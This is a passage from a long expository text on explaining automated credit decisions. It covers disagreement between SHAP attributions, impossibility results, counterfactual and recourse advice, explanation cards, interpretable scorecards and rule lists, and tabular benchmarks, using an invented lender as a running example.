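Applicants with one problem score between 60 and 64, and applicants with two problems score between 53 and 57. The competitor therefore makes the same decision as the invented lender about all eight kinds of applicant. But it would name the late payment as the main reason for refusing the applicant in the example, followed by debts and then income.

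Thackshanaramana measured how often this happens on 24 real datasets from 16 fields, including health care, finance and criminal justice. On each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and one linear model (logistic regression), using three random seeds. All five models made the same yes-or-no prediction for about 68% of test cases. For those cases, Thackshanaramana ranked the features by their SHAP values and compared the rankings from each pair of models, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

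A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models, but only 0.415 between a tree-based model and the linear one. Agreement tended to be lower on datasets with more features. On those with more than 50, the tree–linear average was 0.287, which suggests agreement could also be low for credit models with a thousand variables.

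Many of the disagreements would have changed the reasons given in a refusal letter. Across 20 of the datasets, 77% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features, and 8% had none of the three in common. On a well-known income-prediction dataset, marital status, family relationship and occupation consistently ranked highest for XGBoost, while education, sex and age ranked highest for logistic regression. Someone looking for sex discrimination would see a warning only in the second list. The lists differ partly because the features overlap, since family relationship has values such as "husband" and "wife" that also indicate sex.

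Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that models disagree. The linear model was slightly less accurate (79%, against 82% to 83% for the others), and two models that both predict "yes" may give quite different probabilities. The study also used Tree SHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, so part of the disagreement may come from the software. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

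A further experiment compared XGBoost models that differed only in their random seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that randomness in training plays no part. More likely, the models were identical, because XGBoost's default settings involve almost no randomness. In a separate comparison of neural networks, whose training does involve randomness, 34% of the pairs had a correlation below 0.5.

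This doesn't make the hypothetical lender's letter false, because the letter only has to describe the lender's own model. But when a lender chooses between two equally accurate models, it also chooses which reasons it will give applicants.

### Whether a contribution shows what a change would do

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a model is flexible enough, a SHAP value or an integrated gradient can't by itself show how the score would change if a feature changed slightly. People often read contributions this way, for example by concluding that if income lowered the score, earning a bit more would raise it.

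A model with only one feature, income, shows why. Suppose the reference is an income of €50,000 with a score of 60, and an applicant who earns €30,000 scores 50. Contributions have to add up to the difference between the two scores, so income contributes −10. In one model, the score might rise steadily between those two incomes. In a second, it might fall until €35,000 and then climb steeply. A small pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second, yet income contributes −10 in both.

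The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. First, the contributions add up to the difference from the reference. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and that the reference includes values outside the range of changes in question. It further assumes that the model comes from a family rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way near the person and follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

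Under these assumptions, one can take any behaviour near the person and any number, and find a model in the family that has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its contribution. The proof adjusts the model far away from the person, which changes the contribution but not the nearby behaviour. Now suppose someone uses the contribution to judge whether the score rises or falls with income. Let *sensitivity* be the rate at which they are guaranteed to recognise a falling score, and *specificity* the rate for a rising one. Then:

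sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves the same.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and training may rarely produce the worst models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten neural networks on each and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They checked the answers by moving each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

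The experiments are a good test of how people use contributions, but they are harsh on the contributions themselves. Bilodeau and colleagues judged the direction of an effect from the contribution's sign and size, as some published work does. But the sign also depends on which side of the reference the person is on. In the invented lender's model, low income has a negative contribution even though raising income would help. The researchers' rule would go wrong even on a linear model, where anyone who knew the reference could easily work out the right direction.

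For lending, the theorem rules out treating a feature's contribution to a neural network's output as evidence that changing the feature would help. It doesn't cover linear scorecards. It also doesn't directly cover yes-or-no features like the invented lender's, though the credit card example shows that contributions can mislead for those features too. The theorem doesn't contradict the narrower claim that the contributions correctly divide up the gap between the applicant and the reference.

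Bilodeau and colleagues take their medical example from research on the rules for admitting patients to cancer trials. The researchers had concluded that some of the rules had no effect on a measure of patients' survival because their Shapley values were close to zero. But a rule can have a Shapley value close to zero and still affect that measure, just as the second credit card still mattered.

Anyone who can run the model has a better option: changing the feature and looking at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting a response to small changes in any of ten features, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. A lender could do that many runs in moments, but an applicant usually can't run the model at all.

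### Whether an explanation rules anything out

Günther and colleagues ask a broader question, which is whether an explanation tells its recipient anything at all about how the model treats other people. Their definition starts from what the recipient already knows, namely the prediction for one person and the general kind of model. Let P be the set of all models of that kind that give this prediction, and let E be the smaller set of those that also give the same explanation. For a random sample S of other people, P(S) and E(S) are the combinations of predictions that the models in each set can produce. The explanation is *informative* if, for a large enough sample:

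Pr[ E(S) ⊊ P(S) ] > 0

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out a combination of predictions that was possible before. This is a low bar, because an explanation passes even if it only limits the predictions for people very similar to the applicant.

SHAP fails this test if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but passes if the recipient knows a limit on the depth. Marginal SHAP values, as the software calculates them, depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as an income of €31,417.26. If every feature is continuous, almost nobody else shares such a value. A tree of unlimited depth can reserve tiny branches for those cases, choose outputs there that produce the required SHAP values, and give everyone else any output. A tree with at most K levels has no more than 2^K different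 outputs, so it eventually runs out of branches to reserve.

The negative result holds for any finite number of explanations the recipient collects. The proof uses exact SHAP values from a well-intentioned provider, so the result doesn't depend on dishonesty or calculation errors.

In medicine the assumptions often hold. A doctor who sees from a SHAP value that blood pressure contributed strongly to a patient's predicted risk may infer how the prediction would change if the pressure fell. The SHAP value doesn't justify that inference, because blood pressure is continuous and the doctor usually knows nothing about the model's complexity. It may still correctly describe the prediction for the patient as they are now.

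Credit files fit less well because many of their features are counts or yes-or-no answers that thousands of applicants share. An applicant who knew only that the invented lender used three yes-or-no features could use the contributions to rule out most of the possible tables of eight scores. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for models whose output is constant within each cell of a fixed grid, if every cell contains cases.

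Real tree models also have limited depth, but this is only partly reassuring. An ensemble of 250 trees with six levels each is equivalent to a single tree with up to 1,500 levels. Its SHAP values are formally informative, but the proof relies on a sample of about 2^1500 people. The definition also only classifies an explanation as informative or not, and Günther and colleagues leave open how much information it carries.

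The theorem also sets a strict standard, because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that treats one exact income differently from all others, so an applicant who assumed that their lender had no such model would usually be right. But the theorem shows that the applicant would be relying on an assumption about the model and not on the explanation. That is a serious problem if the explanation is supposed to help someone check the model.

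### When the organisation being questioned chooses the method

The lender chooses the model, the attribution method, the reference and the grouping of the features, and the applicant sees only the result. The lender also has an interest in which reasons the applicant is given. If it would rather not disclose that it marks people down for low incomes, it can use Shapley values and a letter that lists only two reasons, which leaves income out. Each choice would be defensible on its own, so nobody could call the letter false.

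Explanations can also be made to look better than the model they describe. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey research showing that explanations can conceal discrimination, and conclude that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model is fair. Their conclusion is convincing when an auditor has only the explanations. But an auditor who can run the model and has data on the people it scored can test directly how it treats different groups.

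The conflict of interest can do harm even when nobody intends to deceive. A team that tries three methods will naturally prefer the one whose reasons look most sensible. But an odd reason is often the best clue to an error, such as a mislabelled column or a feature that shouldn't be in the model. US law partly guards against this by forbidding lenders to omit a principal reason just because it looks odd, but lenders still have considerable freedom to decide which reasons are principal.

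### Matching methods to legal requirements

EU law doesn't name an approved method, so researchers have tried to work out which ones fit its requirements. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They then weighted each property by how strongly a given article of the AI Act seems to require it, which produced a compliance score between 0 and 1 for each method and article. Some of the property scores were:

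| Method | Names only features that matter | Misses no feature that matters | Stable | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The scores are expert judgements, not measurements. The researchers started with estimates from ChatGPT, then reviewed the literature and changed all of them. They warn that the scores only compare the ten methods with one another and don't prove that any method complies with the law.

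SHAP's scores still look generous. It scored 5 for missing nothing, yet it gave a value of zero to a credit card that was worth 5 points to the applicant. Its score of 4 for resisting manipulation also fits badly with the research that Popoola and Sheppard survey, which includes successful attempts to manipulate SHAP's results. SHAP may well deserve to rank above LIME, but a high score doesn't mean a developer can send out SHAP values alone, because Article 86 also seems to cover factors outside the model.

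*The explanation dialogues* presented legal scholars with explanations from current methods and asked how they measured up to the GDPR. The scholars ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the study could not establish that any one method complied. It appeared in January 2025, a month before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, so the scholars were working with a less settled standard than today's. By 2026 the subject had grown enough for Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber to publish a systematic review, whose title refers to the "law-XAI translation gap" (XAI is short for explainable AI).

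### How far better practice can help

Defenders of attributions have answers to many of these criticisms. The simplest is for the lender to set the method, the reference and the grouping of features in writing before making any decisions. This makes letters comparable and stops staff from picking whichever result they like best. It would work better if a regulator could see the choices and the reasons for them. Setting these choices in advance doesn't help with interactions between features, and it helps with overlapping features only if the lender has grouped them well.

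A provider can also report how reliable each explanation is. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) suggest showing how stable the SHAP values are and whether interactions between features are weak enough for the values to mean what people expect. In the applicant's case, such a check would give a useful warning about income and debts.

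Thackshanaramana proposes measuring agreement between models instead. The provider trains several, calculates the rank correlation for every pair and takes the average. When four models had an average above 0.7 for a case, a fifth had an 89% chance of agreeing with them, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana would send cases below 0.5 to a human reviewer and not report any one model's explanation as the official reason.

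The score helps judge how much an explanation reveals about the data in general, but it is a poor test for a refusal letter. The invented lender used one particular model to refuse the applicant, so it has to give the reasons behind that model's decision, even if four other models would have produced different ones. The lender could break US law by withholding that model's reasons.

Agreement between methods is more relevant, because all the methods describe the same model. Every method used here ranks high debts first for this applicant, so the lender can safely do the same. The methods differ only in what they rank next, and the lender can avoid choosing between them by naming all three reasons. This doesn't work when dozens of features have similar contributions, because a list of thirty reasons would be too long to be useful.

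The case for attributions is strongest in debugging. Günther and colleagues accept this use, as do Afroogh and colleagues, who otherwise want to abandon post-hoc explanations for users. A developer who notices that an internal reference number contributes heavily to many scores can change the number, rerun the model and find out within minutes whether something is wrong, so a misleading attribution does little harm. An applicant who treats the −12.5 for high debts as advice can't check it this way, and could spend a year paying off the debts and still be refused.

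## Telling people what would have changed the decision

An applicant who hopes to do better next time needs to know which changes would get them over the threshold. A *counterfactual explanation* describes the smallest change to the data that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining automated decisions this way in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to disclose it. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation, in which people are told how a change in their data would have altered the result.

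For the invented lender, one can simply try every possible change to the data of the applicant with 42 points:

| Problems removed | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High debts | 57 | refuse |
| Low income | 52 | refuse |
| Late payment | 50 | refuse |
| High debts and late payment | 65 | approve |
| High debts and low income | 62 | approve |
| Low income and late payment | 60 | approve |
| All three | 70 | approve |

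The applicant can get the loan without changing their debts, even though the debts contribute most to the 28-point gap. A feature's contribution is its share of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference, while approval depends on which combinations of changes bring the score to 60.

### How software finds the smallest change

Trying everything is impossible when a model has hundreds of features and some of them, like income, can take any value. Wachter and colleagues treat the task as an optimisation problem:

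arg min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ the changed data, f the model, y′ the output the applicant wants and d the distance between the two sets of data. The first term measures how far the new output is from y′, and λ sets the weight of that term. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and tries again until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from several random points can produce different answers, and Wachter and colleagues think a choice of answers will often help people more than the single closest one.

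"Smallest" depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, the typical distance between people's values and the median. Dividing by it puts pounds of income and years of employment on a common scale. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences favours answers that change only a few features.

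They tested several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With plain squared distances, the software proposed impossible earlier grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the distance above, it left those grades unchanged and altered the exam score. For the two Black students among the five examples, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because it describes only one change that would lead to a different result.

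The method needs adjusting for the invented lender. If the target is a score of exactly 60, the formula treats 65 as a miss, so it would select the one pair of changes that only just succeeds. The distance formula also divides by zero for high debts, because four in five applicants don't have them and the median deviation is therefore zero.

Vidal and Ferry drop the exact target and look for the closest *feasible* x′ that changes the decision, however far past the threshold the score goes. Under this version, the three successful pairs tie if every change counts equally. Vidal and Ferry also warn that gradient-based searches like the one Wachter and colleagues used can return a much larger change than necessary, or find nothing when an answer exists. Exact methods can prove that no smaller change would work. Parmentier and Vidal's method does this for ensembles of decision trees by writing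 every branch of every tree as a constraint.

### From changed data to steps a person can take

A correct counterfactual can still be useless, for example if it requires someone to become younger. Research on *recourse* therefore restricts the search to changes that people can make. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, list typical restrictions for lending. Nobody can choose their age, some features can move in only one direction, and anyone who adds three years to their account history will also be three years older.

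If the late payment is genuine, the invented applicant can change the decision only by both raising their income and clearing their debts. If the payment belonged to a stranger, getting it removed may be the easiest step, but the applicant will still need to take one more.

Some people could not have changed the decision. Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets and checked every change that wasn't plainly impossible. With logistic regression on home-equity credit data, 41.0% of the applicants the model refused could have succeeded by changing one feature, 36.8% would have had to change two or more, and 22.2% could do nothing. With XGBoost on the same data, 53.1% could do nothing. The real share who could do nothing would be higher, since a change can be possible in principle but out of reach for a particular person.

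The researchers then listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores for each refused applicant, as a lender might in a refusal notice. For the logistic regression model, 77.3% of the lists contained no feature that could have changed the decision by itself. That figure overstates SHAP's failure, because 59% of the applicants had no such feature to list. Among applicants who had at least one, the lists left out all such features about 45% of the time.

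Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a *responsiveness score*, the share of a person's possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. All three of the invented applicant's scores are zero, which correctly shows that no single change is enough. When a person has no route to approval, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. A US lender couldn't withhold the principal reasons from a refusal notice, because the law requires them even if the applicant can't act on them. The lender could still use the scores to decide what advice to add.

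Advice also has to account for the effort a change would take. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that distances based on a lender's data don't measure effort. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, but neither figure reflects how hard the applicant would find it to earn more. That effort differs from person to person, and the lender could estimate it well only by collecting details about people's health, families and plans that it shouldn't have. Offering several options and letting the applicant choose is less intrusive, though each option reveals a little more about the model.

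One action can change several of the features a model uses. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant takes a better-paid job because a lender wanted a higher income. The new job resets their length of employment, which the model also uses, and the lender refuses them again. Had they waited for a raise, both features would have improved. Side effects could also help an applicant. No change to a single feature would reverse the decision for the invented applicant, but a better-paid job might, if it raised their income enough to pay off their debts as well and took the score to 62.

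*Causal recourse* builds these effects into the search. It looks for the least costly action *a* for which

P(the model approves | x, do(a)) ≥ t

where do(a) means that the person carries out the action, and t is the chance of success that the adviser wants. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out of their own method, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and that people can check their data for mistakes without one. That is reasonable for finding errors, but advice about changing jobs depends on what the new job will do to the rest of the file.

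Making advice practical can hide what counted against someone. A letter advising the invented applicant to earn more and clear their debts would be sound, but it wouldn't mention the late payment. If that payment was a stranger's, the applicant would never find out. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about characteristics that people can't change, such as race. Advice leaves these out, although they may be the best grounds for a complaint. A lender should therefore give its advice alongside the reasons for refusal.

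The lender also chooses which outcome its advice aims for. Barocas and colleagues note that the changes that would qualify someone for a high-interest loan may differ from those that would qualify them for a low-interest one. A lender could base its advice on whichever loan is most profitable for it, and the applicant might not realise that a better one was possible.

### How sound advice stops working

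More of a helpful change does not always help, though people tend to assume it does. In one of Cheon and colleagues' models, an applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Reducing this to 66% would have led to approval, but reducing it to 55% would not. Approval became possible again only below about 50%. The model would have approved another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, only if their income *fell* by at least 581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic for an actual credit model to learn to reward lower incomes. Cheon and colleagues' example uses public data, not a working lender's, but it shows that ordinary training can produce such a rule. A lender can prevent this by requiring that the score never fall as income rises.

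The model may also change before the person reapplies. Suppose the invented applicant raises their income and gets the late payment removed, which should give exactly 60 points, but the lender has updated its model to subtract 11 points for high debts instead of 10. The applicant scores 59 and is refused. If they had cleared their debts instead of raising their income, they would have scored 65 under both versions.

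*ElliCE* (2026) presents a method for finding safer advice by looking for changes that would succeed under every model that fits the data almost as well as the lender's own. It uses a simplified description of that set of models. The method protects applicants when the lender retrains on similar data and gets a slightly different model, but less so when the world changes. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that both ordinary and robust advice can fail when there are trends over time. If typical incomes rise while someone works towards a target, reaching it may no longer be enough. Forecasting from past data reduces this problem but can't remove it.

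A legal solution would be simpler. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had changed. The lender, which controls model updates, would then bear the risk they create. An open-ended promise would be hard to justify, since interest rates and the applicant's other circumstances can change a lot in three years. A promise lasting six or twelve months, provided that nothing else in the file got worse, would cover many cases where people act on the advice promptly.

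### Explanation cards

Even if the model stays the same, the applicant needs to know how far they can rely on the advice. Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards in 2026 to show this. Their starting example is a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests increasing the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and reapply at 34.

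Her plan depends on a balance above $14,000, or a higher income, not counting against her (*monotonicity*), and on the advice still working when she is two years older (*stability of the counterfactual*). She may also assume that people like her would get the same advice, which the researchers call *stability around the input*. An ordinary counterfactual establishes only that one exact set of data would have led to approval, so it guarantees none of this. By the time she has saved the money, her data will no longer match that set.

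A card adds the missing conditions. The researchers' main example uses a decision tree trained on South German Credit, a public dataset of old loans with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM). The card for one applicant covers the following points:

- **The decision and the advice.** The system refused the loan because the applicant had no savings. They should open a savings account and build it up to 100 DM.
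- **When the advice holds.** It remains valid as long as their savings are above 100 DM and they "do not open a checking account". Their housing and any other credits make no difference.
- **What could undo it.** Changes in other features, such as their job or the number of people who depend on them financially, may lead to another refusal.
- **Who else it applies to.** Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

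The warning about the checking account shows why the conditions matter. Someone opening a savings account could easily open a checking account at the same time and lose the benefit of following the advice. The condition is also odd enough that a reviewer might ask why the model has it. A second card, for a model that predicts income, advises getting a master's degree and working 32 hours a week instead of 25. Its guarantee still holds if the person works longer hours, but not if they get a doctorate.

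Decision trees make these conditions easy to calculate. The software finds the leaf that the changed data would reach and collects the tests on the path to it, such as whether savings exceed 100 DM. These tests define a range for each feature, and anyone whose data fall within all the ranges gets the same favourable result. To find the similar applicants, the software looks for people who reach the same unfavourable leaf as this applicant and would reach the favourable one if their data changed in the same way.

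Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with at least one of the two kinds of stability is informative, in the sense of their earlier theorem on what an explanation can rule out. A counterfactual with neither is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function, and monotonicity alone doesn't change that. Even a tiny region of stability is enough to make a counterfactual informative, so a card's practical value comes from stating how large the region is, which lets the applicant judge whether they are likely to stay inside it.

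The guarantee covers only the current model, not an updated one or rules that the lender applies outside the model. The lender could truthfully write on the invented applicant's card that clearing the debts and removing the late payment would result in 65 points, that a higher income would do no harm, and that a new late payment would lead to another refusal. If the lender also rejected anyone who had applied three times in a month, the card would need to include that rule too, because an applicant following the advice might keep reapplying.

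Cards are also harder to produce for the large ensembles that many lenders use. Combining the tests from hundreds of trees may leave only a very narrow range for each feature. The lender could still search for a wider region, but would have to prove that it contained no refusals. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested with users whether cards reduce misunderstandings.

### Whether advice invites gaming

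Lenders have a reason to be wary of giving such precise instructions, because an applicant might change the data without becoming more likely to repay. For example, they could move a debt to a lender that doesn't report to credit bureaus, which would improve their file without changing their finances. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* gives the example of a university that favours applicants from homes with many books. Buying 1,000 books would improve someone's chances of admission, but not their academic ability unless they read them.

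The force of this objection depends on what the advice recommends. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, contrast two ways to get an interview for a software job. A master's degree teaches people to program, so it makes them better candidates. Frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is usually a *result* of being a good programmer, and simple tools can fake it. If many applicants use those tools, the activity stops predicting ability. The employer's next model then gives it no weight, and the people who followed the advice are rejected again, so the bad advice harms them as well as the employer.

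König and colleagues therefore favour *improvement-focused* recourse, which changes the condition in causal recourse to:

P(the person is qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t

In lending, "qualified" would mean that the person would repay. The researchers compared this improvement-focused method with ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse in several simulations, including one based on real data about college grades. They made superficial changes easier than real improvements, then retrained each model on a mixture of old cases and people who had followed the advice. In the college test, retraining cut the acceptance rate among those people by nearly 80% for both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse, but didn't change it for the improvement-focused method. This setup was hard on the other two methods, but superficial changes often are easier.

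Advice to change a genuine cause can still fail. In another of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts them. The applicants it rejects have no degree and lack autonomy, which also matters for the job but isn't recorded. If they all get degrees, only about 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the updated model rejects everyone with a degree. An adviser who required at least an even chance of real improvement wouldn't have recommended the degree to them.

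The main difficulty is that lenders rarely know what causes repayment. Their models learn which features are correlated with it, and König and colleagues acknowledge that full causal knowledge is seldom available. Common sense is enough for some features, since someone who pays off their debts has more money left each month to repay a new loan. For others, such as length of residence, a lender may have no idea whether a change would affect repayment, and should be cautious about recommending one.

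Keeping the model secret doesn't reliably prevent gaming, because people can try to game a model without seeing it. Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection, where precise advice on how to change a decision could help fraudsters. Most loan applicants aren't fraudsters, and a lender should welcome much of what they would do with the advice.

Correcting an error needs separate treatment. Removing a stranger's late payment, recorded by mistake in the applicant's file, doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay, so a search limited to real improvements would never suggest it. The correction isn't gaming either, because the applicant was always as likely to repay as the corrected file indicates.

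## Using models simple enough to read directly

Most of the methods described so far are meant for models that nobody can read. A lender can avoid much of the work of applying them by choosing an interpretable model, as the invented lender did with its one-line formula.

### Scorecards, rule lists and trees

To build a credit scorecard, developers usually sort each feature into bands and measure how well each band separates good borrowers from bad. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, give the standard measure, called the *weight of evidence*:

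weight of evidence = ln (share of good borrowers in the band / share of bad borrowers in the band)

If 20% of the borrowers who repaid and 40% of those who defaulted had low incomes, the value for low income is ln(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.69. The developer then uses logistic regression to fit a weight for each feature and converts the results into points.

Some scorecards are short enough to add up in one's head. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one with five items that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Two or more prior arrests add a point, being 18 to 24 adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which corresponds to a 26.9% risk.

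A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits decides the case. Another of Rudin's examples is a rule list learned from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A *sparse* decision tree has only a few such conditions, arranged in branches.

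To find a short list or tree, software can look for the model that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the price of each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the number of possible models is enormous, but the software for it has improved greatly. Vidal and Ferry report that, with help from better hardware, leading solvers for one common class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

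The invented lender's decisions also fit into a rule list:

1. If income is low and debts are high, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is low and there is a late payment, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if debts are high and there is a late payment, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

This list gives the same result as the formula for all eight kinds of applicant. The applicant with all three problems meets the top rule, so the stated reason is low income and high debts, which leaves out the late payment. If the second rule came first, the reason would be low income and the late payment. So someone can read a whole rule list and still get only a partial explanation of their own case.

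### Additive models

An *additive model* replaces the points in a scorecard with curves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the general formula:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here y is the prediction, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that turns one feature's value into a contribution. A widely used version, the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), builds its curves from many small decision trees.

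Suppose the invented lender dropped its interaction and used a curve for income that subtracts 8 points at €15,000, 5 points at €20,000 and nothing from €30,000. An applicant who earned €20,000 and had high debts and a late payment would score 70 − 5 − 10 − 8 = 47. The model calculates the score by adding these contributions, so they don't have to be estimated. Everyone who earned €20,000 would lose the same 5 points, whatever else was in their file. In an ensemble of trees, by contrast, Koike found that people with the same value for a feature had widely varying SHAP values, and the charts didn't show which other features were responsible.

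The function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. When a model predicts a probability p, the scale is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so equal contributions can change the probability by different amounts. In Rudin's arrest scorecard, going from 1 point to 0 lowers the risk from 50.0% to 26.9%, while going from 0 to −1 lowers it from 26.9% to 11.9%.

Many additive models also include terms for pairs of features. The invented lender's formula has one, the 5-point interaction between income and debts. The lender could also write the same model like this:

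score = 50 + 10A + 15N − 5(A × N) − 8L

A is 1 if income is adequate, and N is 1 if debts are not high. Every applicant's score is the same as before, but an adequate income now seems to be worth 10 points instead of 5. Both versions are correct, so the formula doesn't determine how many points belong to income alone. The lender can still tell the applicant that low income and high debts together took off 20 points and the late payment took off 8.

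### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. The argument has three premises:

- Post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful to the model they explain.
- High-stakes decisions need explanations that are faithful.
- When the features are meaningful, as in most tables of data about people, an interpretable model usually loses little or no accuracy.

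Rudin argues against post-hoc explanations on the grounds that a perfect stand-in would make the original model unnecessary, an argument Afroogh and colleagues later repeated. Rudin adds that a stand-in can predict well while using the wrong features. For example, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may depend only on features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. This is a good objection to stand-ins, but it does not apply to rerunning the lender's own model without the late payment, so Rudin's statement that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong.

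*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) explains the need for faithfulness by pointing out that researchers developed the field mainly for low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements, whereas even one mistake may be too many in a high-stakes decision. Rudin also argues that seeing the whole model is useful in practice because it shows what the model leaves out. For example, COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but many may not know this.

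Short models also reduce the chance of errors in the data. COMPAS needs more than 130 items, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With only three items, about 3% would. On the Florida data, the rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

Still, a faithful explanation of a bad prediction doesn't help the person the prediction is about. If an interpretable model made many more mistakes than a complex one, a lender using it would refuse more applicants who would have repaid. The argument for interpretable models therefore depends heavily on the premise that they are about as accurate.

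### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Rudin expects simple models to lose little accuracy for a theoretical reason. Among the many models that fit the same data almost equally well, at least one is probably simple. This isn't guaranteed, and a new kind of model can predict much better than the simple ones.

Rudin also had practical evidence. In a 2018 competition to explain credit predictions, set by the scoring company FICO, interpretable models did as well as opaque ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms were within 1% of each other on the same data. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes and correcting the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, went further, stating that interpretable models generally lose no accuracy even when the data stay fixed.

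Benchmarks can test that stronger claim. They now include *pretrained tabular models*, which learn from huge numbers of tables, mostly artificial ones, before they see a lender's data. Such a model takes in the lender's past cases together with the new applicant and makes a prediction without fitting a new formula. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the October 2026 results from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Its main measure is Elo, a rating borrowed from chess, with 1,000 for a standard random forest. The last column of this table shows how much lower the error of the best method for each dataset was, on average:

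| Model | Kind | Elo | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | Additive | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

On the usual Elo scale, these ratings mean that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 98%. The last column implies smaller differences in error, with the EBM's roughly 4% higher than LightGBM's and 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. The same calculation with the results in *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, puts the EBM's error about 7% above LightGBM's.

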